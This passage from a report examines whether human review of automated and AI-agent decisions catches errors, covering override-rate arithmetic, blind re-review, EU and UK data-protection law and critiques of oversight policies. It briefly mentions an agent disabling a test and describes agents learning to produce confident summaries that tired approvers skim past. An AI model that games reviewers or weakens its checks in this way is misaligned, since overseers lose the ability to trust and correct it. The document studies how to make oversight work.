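The override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect. In the example it is 0.64%, from 14 correct overrides and 50 incorrect ones. A team that fixed 64 errors and overturned nothing else would have the same rate, but would leave 36 errors instead of 136. A team that overturned 64 decisions at random would also have the same rate, but on average would fix fewer than one error and introduce about 63.

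Some regulators have nevertheless treated frequent agreement as a warning sign. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance suggesting that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But as with Anthropic's approval rates, near-total agreement may only mean that the machine is usually right. Requiring a 5% override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers would have to change 500 decisions, of which at most 100 are wrong, so at least 400 of the changes would be mistakes.

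Changes in the disagreement rate are somewhat more informative than the rate itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether disagreement declines over a session or as the agent's work grows more complex. Either decline would point more to tired reviewers than to a better agent. The comparison requires randomly assigned cases, because reviewers who leave hard cases until later would produce a similar pattern.

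#### Time and use of evidence

Time per case can rule out careful review but can't establish it. A reviewer who approves a 2,000-word transcript in eight seconds has not read it, since that would take about eight minutes at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who keeps it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues regard it as a sign of waning attention when review times fall while approval rates stay constant, or when review times do not rise with the complexity of the case. They also propose checking whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise. Software can record whether a reviewer opened the command log before accepting an agent's report of success, which is more direct evidence of careful review than time per case.

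#### Blind re-review

The blind second reading described earlier can also test a review step, if the second reader knows neither the machine's decision nor the first reviewer's. The second reader needs more time or better information than the first. Otherwise, the result will mostly measure how much two hurried reviewers disagree.

With this method, an organisation can find a review step's net effect on accuracy by re-examining only the overrides, because the step changed nothing else. In the example, experts could judge the 64 overrides, find that 14 were right and 50 wrong, and conclude that the step had added a net 36 errors, without having to find the 86 errors that everyone missed. The pipeline must record the machine's decision before the reviewer acts. The experts should also see the overrides mixed with other cases, so that they don't know which decisions a reviewer changed.

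Re-reading the cases where human reviewers overrode the automated decision shows whether human review currently helps, and planting known errors shows how much more it could catch.

#### Outcomes with and without the step

The most complete test randomly assigns some cases to skip the human step, as the MASAI trial did with the second radiologist. It can detect effects that no study of individual verdicts can, such as the harm from delay, or the carelessness of developers who assume a reviewer will catch their mistakes.

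Such a trial would also need about 14,500 cases in each group, with the right answer known for every case, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 100 and 136 errors per 10,000. Skipping review is hard to defend where a single error could be catastrophic. A sensible compromise is to run the trial on reversible decisions and rely on seeds and re-reviews for the rest, though reviewers may behave differently when more is at stake.

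### What the law requires

Data protection law has a narrower concern, which is whether a person took a real part in a decision about an individual. It has little bearing on an agent that disables a test, but it may well apply to a pipeline that suspends a user's account because a classifier flagged their messages.

#### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. European regulators have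 held since 2017 that a token human review does not exempt a decision from Article 22.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. So having a person act on the score is not enough to avoid the rule if that person mostly follows it. The phrase does not specify how strong the reliance must be, and a lender who follows accurate scores after careful thought may be hard to distinguish from one who follows them by habit.

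The court added in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. People can hardly contest a decision at a hearing without knowing its grounds.

The largest fine so far under Article 22 concerns a company accused of having no human step. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal. The finding does little to establish how much human scrutiny would be enough. The case also shows how slow an outside remedy can be, since the drivers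 complained in 2020.

#### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

On 5 February 2026, new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, but decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, face tighter limits. According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from prohibiting such decisions, with exceptions, to giving people a right to challenge them.

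The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the most detailed official account of what "meaningful" requires. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
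- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, and must meet these criteria every time. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system. The ICO also expects a record of how the person took part. In one of its examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

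This approach can conflict with the cheapest way to divide the work. In the earlier threshold example, the pipeline blocked the most suspicious actions automatically and sent only the uncertain ones to a reviewer. If it suspended people's accounts the same way, no person would take part in the suspensions that looked clearest, and the organisation would have to provide the legal safeguards for them. The organisation could instead have people review every suspension, but the added volume would help wear reviewers down.

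The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

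The ICO is also collecting evidence on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator cites human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging safeguard. Given the result with 1,053 testers, an organisation that relies on such approvals should measure how many bad actions its approvers stop.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse its outputs.

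These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

| Rule | What it requires of the human step | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA | More than a token part in significant decisions, without leaning heavily on a score | Whether the person's decisions are better than the machine's |
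| UK provisions, with the ICO's draft guidance | Active review of each decision by a trained person who can change it | How many errors that person catches or introduces |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | The ability to understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | How often overseers use that ability well |

The reviewers in the worked example could satisfy the conditions in the middle column. They examine every case in advance, have authority to change the decision, and sometimes do. But they also raise the number of wrong decisions by more than a third. Legal compliance may still protect people by giving them somebody to appeal to, but it is poor evidence that a review step catches errors.

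### The case against relying on human review

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" involvement, but none of those seven gave a standard for judging whether involvement was meaningful. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt.

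His evidence comes from several fields. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

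The evidence on police applies more directly to AI oversight than the evidence on judges, because the police had the same job as an analyst reviewing a queue of mostly false flags. A judge who detains someone despite a low score may be acting on a value that the score omits rather than making an error. However, racial disparities among people with the same score make that hard to accept as a general explanation. Green also reports a contrary finding that staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

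Green's argument about legitimacy does not depend entirely on these error rates. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing because they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it changes no decisions, and that if it does change them, it must be good enough to justify doing so. By the same reasoning, reviewers who are there to catch errors must sometimes change the result, and an organisation should be able to show that their changes are improvements.

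A related criticism is that people can be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed well-known accidents involving automated systems and found this pattern. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, two of whom the department had disciplined, although he had himself put the system's error rate at 96%. These cases show that blame is sometimes shifted this way, but they do not establish how often.

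A coding agent's user could end up in the same position. After 50 approval prompts, they approve a deletion and the log shows their name beside the command, but somebody else chose to rely on prompts that people seldom read.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and claim that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes in training, tired reviewers will reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which reviewers then scrutinize less.

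Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without a new experiment, and the evidence for lasting skill loss among people who oversee agents is mostly indirect. It comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Practice can also improve reviewers, as it seems to have done for the experienced fact-checkers in the complementarity experiments. However, those fact-checkers did the research themselves, while an approver mostly reads what an agent has done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly perform the underlying task without AI. Scoring those exercises over several months would show whether skill is declining.

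They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. The second task is harder, but that does not show that people cannot learn it. Reid and colleagues note that agents interacting with one another can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene, a limit that practice would not remove.

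### Values, independence and authority

Defenders of human review reply that people contribute things a model lacks, regardless of what share of problems they catch. There are three versions of this argument, some stronger than others.

The argument from values is strongest where the decision belongs to the person making it. For example, only the user can consent to the deletion of their files. But answers given one prompt at a time are an unreliable record of what people want. Participants in Yan's experiment often approved actions they had earlier ruled out, so one of the two answers did not reflect their wishes. Risk scores can also shift people's values without anyone noticing. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. These findings favour asking people what matters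 to them before they see the machine's assessment, and checking later whether they stand by the answer.

Independence is easier to test, and is often weaker than defenders assume. People's errors differ from a model's in some tasks, but Anthropic's testers rarely caught what the classifier had missed. The Allegheny staff are the best counterexample, perhaps because they had information about the family that the score left out. An organisation can measure independence by having reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's, and again afterwards. Suppose reviewers are at first right on 40 of the cases that the machine got wrong, but switch to the machine's answer on 25 of them. Seeing the machine's verdict has then removed most of what they could have contributed. Green and Mitchell et al. both recommend having reviewers commit to a verdict first, though users may dislike the extra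 work.

Only people and organisations can answer to a court or lose a job, and better classifiers won't change that. But the reviewer isn't necessarily the right person to answer. The Dutch regulator fined Uber, not the people who handled the drivers' cases. Formal authority also achieves nothing if warnings don't reach the people who hold it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. An organisation can test whether its reviewers have real authority by checking its records for how often they halted something a manager wanted to continue, how long the halt lasted, and what happened to the reviewer afterwards.

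Green would place the main responsibility on the people who choose the system and its staffing. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight works, then obtain public approval before adopting it. The proposal suits a risk score that stays the same for years better than an agent that its developer replaces every few months, because each new version can change both the errors and the reviewers' ability to catch them. The evidence would need an expiry date, and someone would have to pay to repeat the tests.
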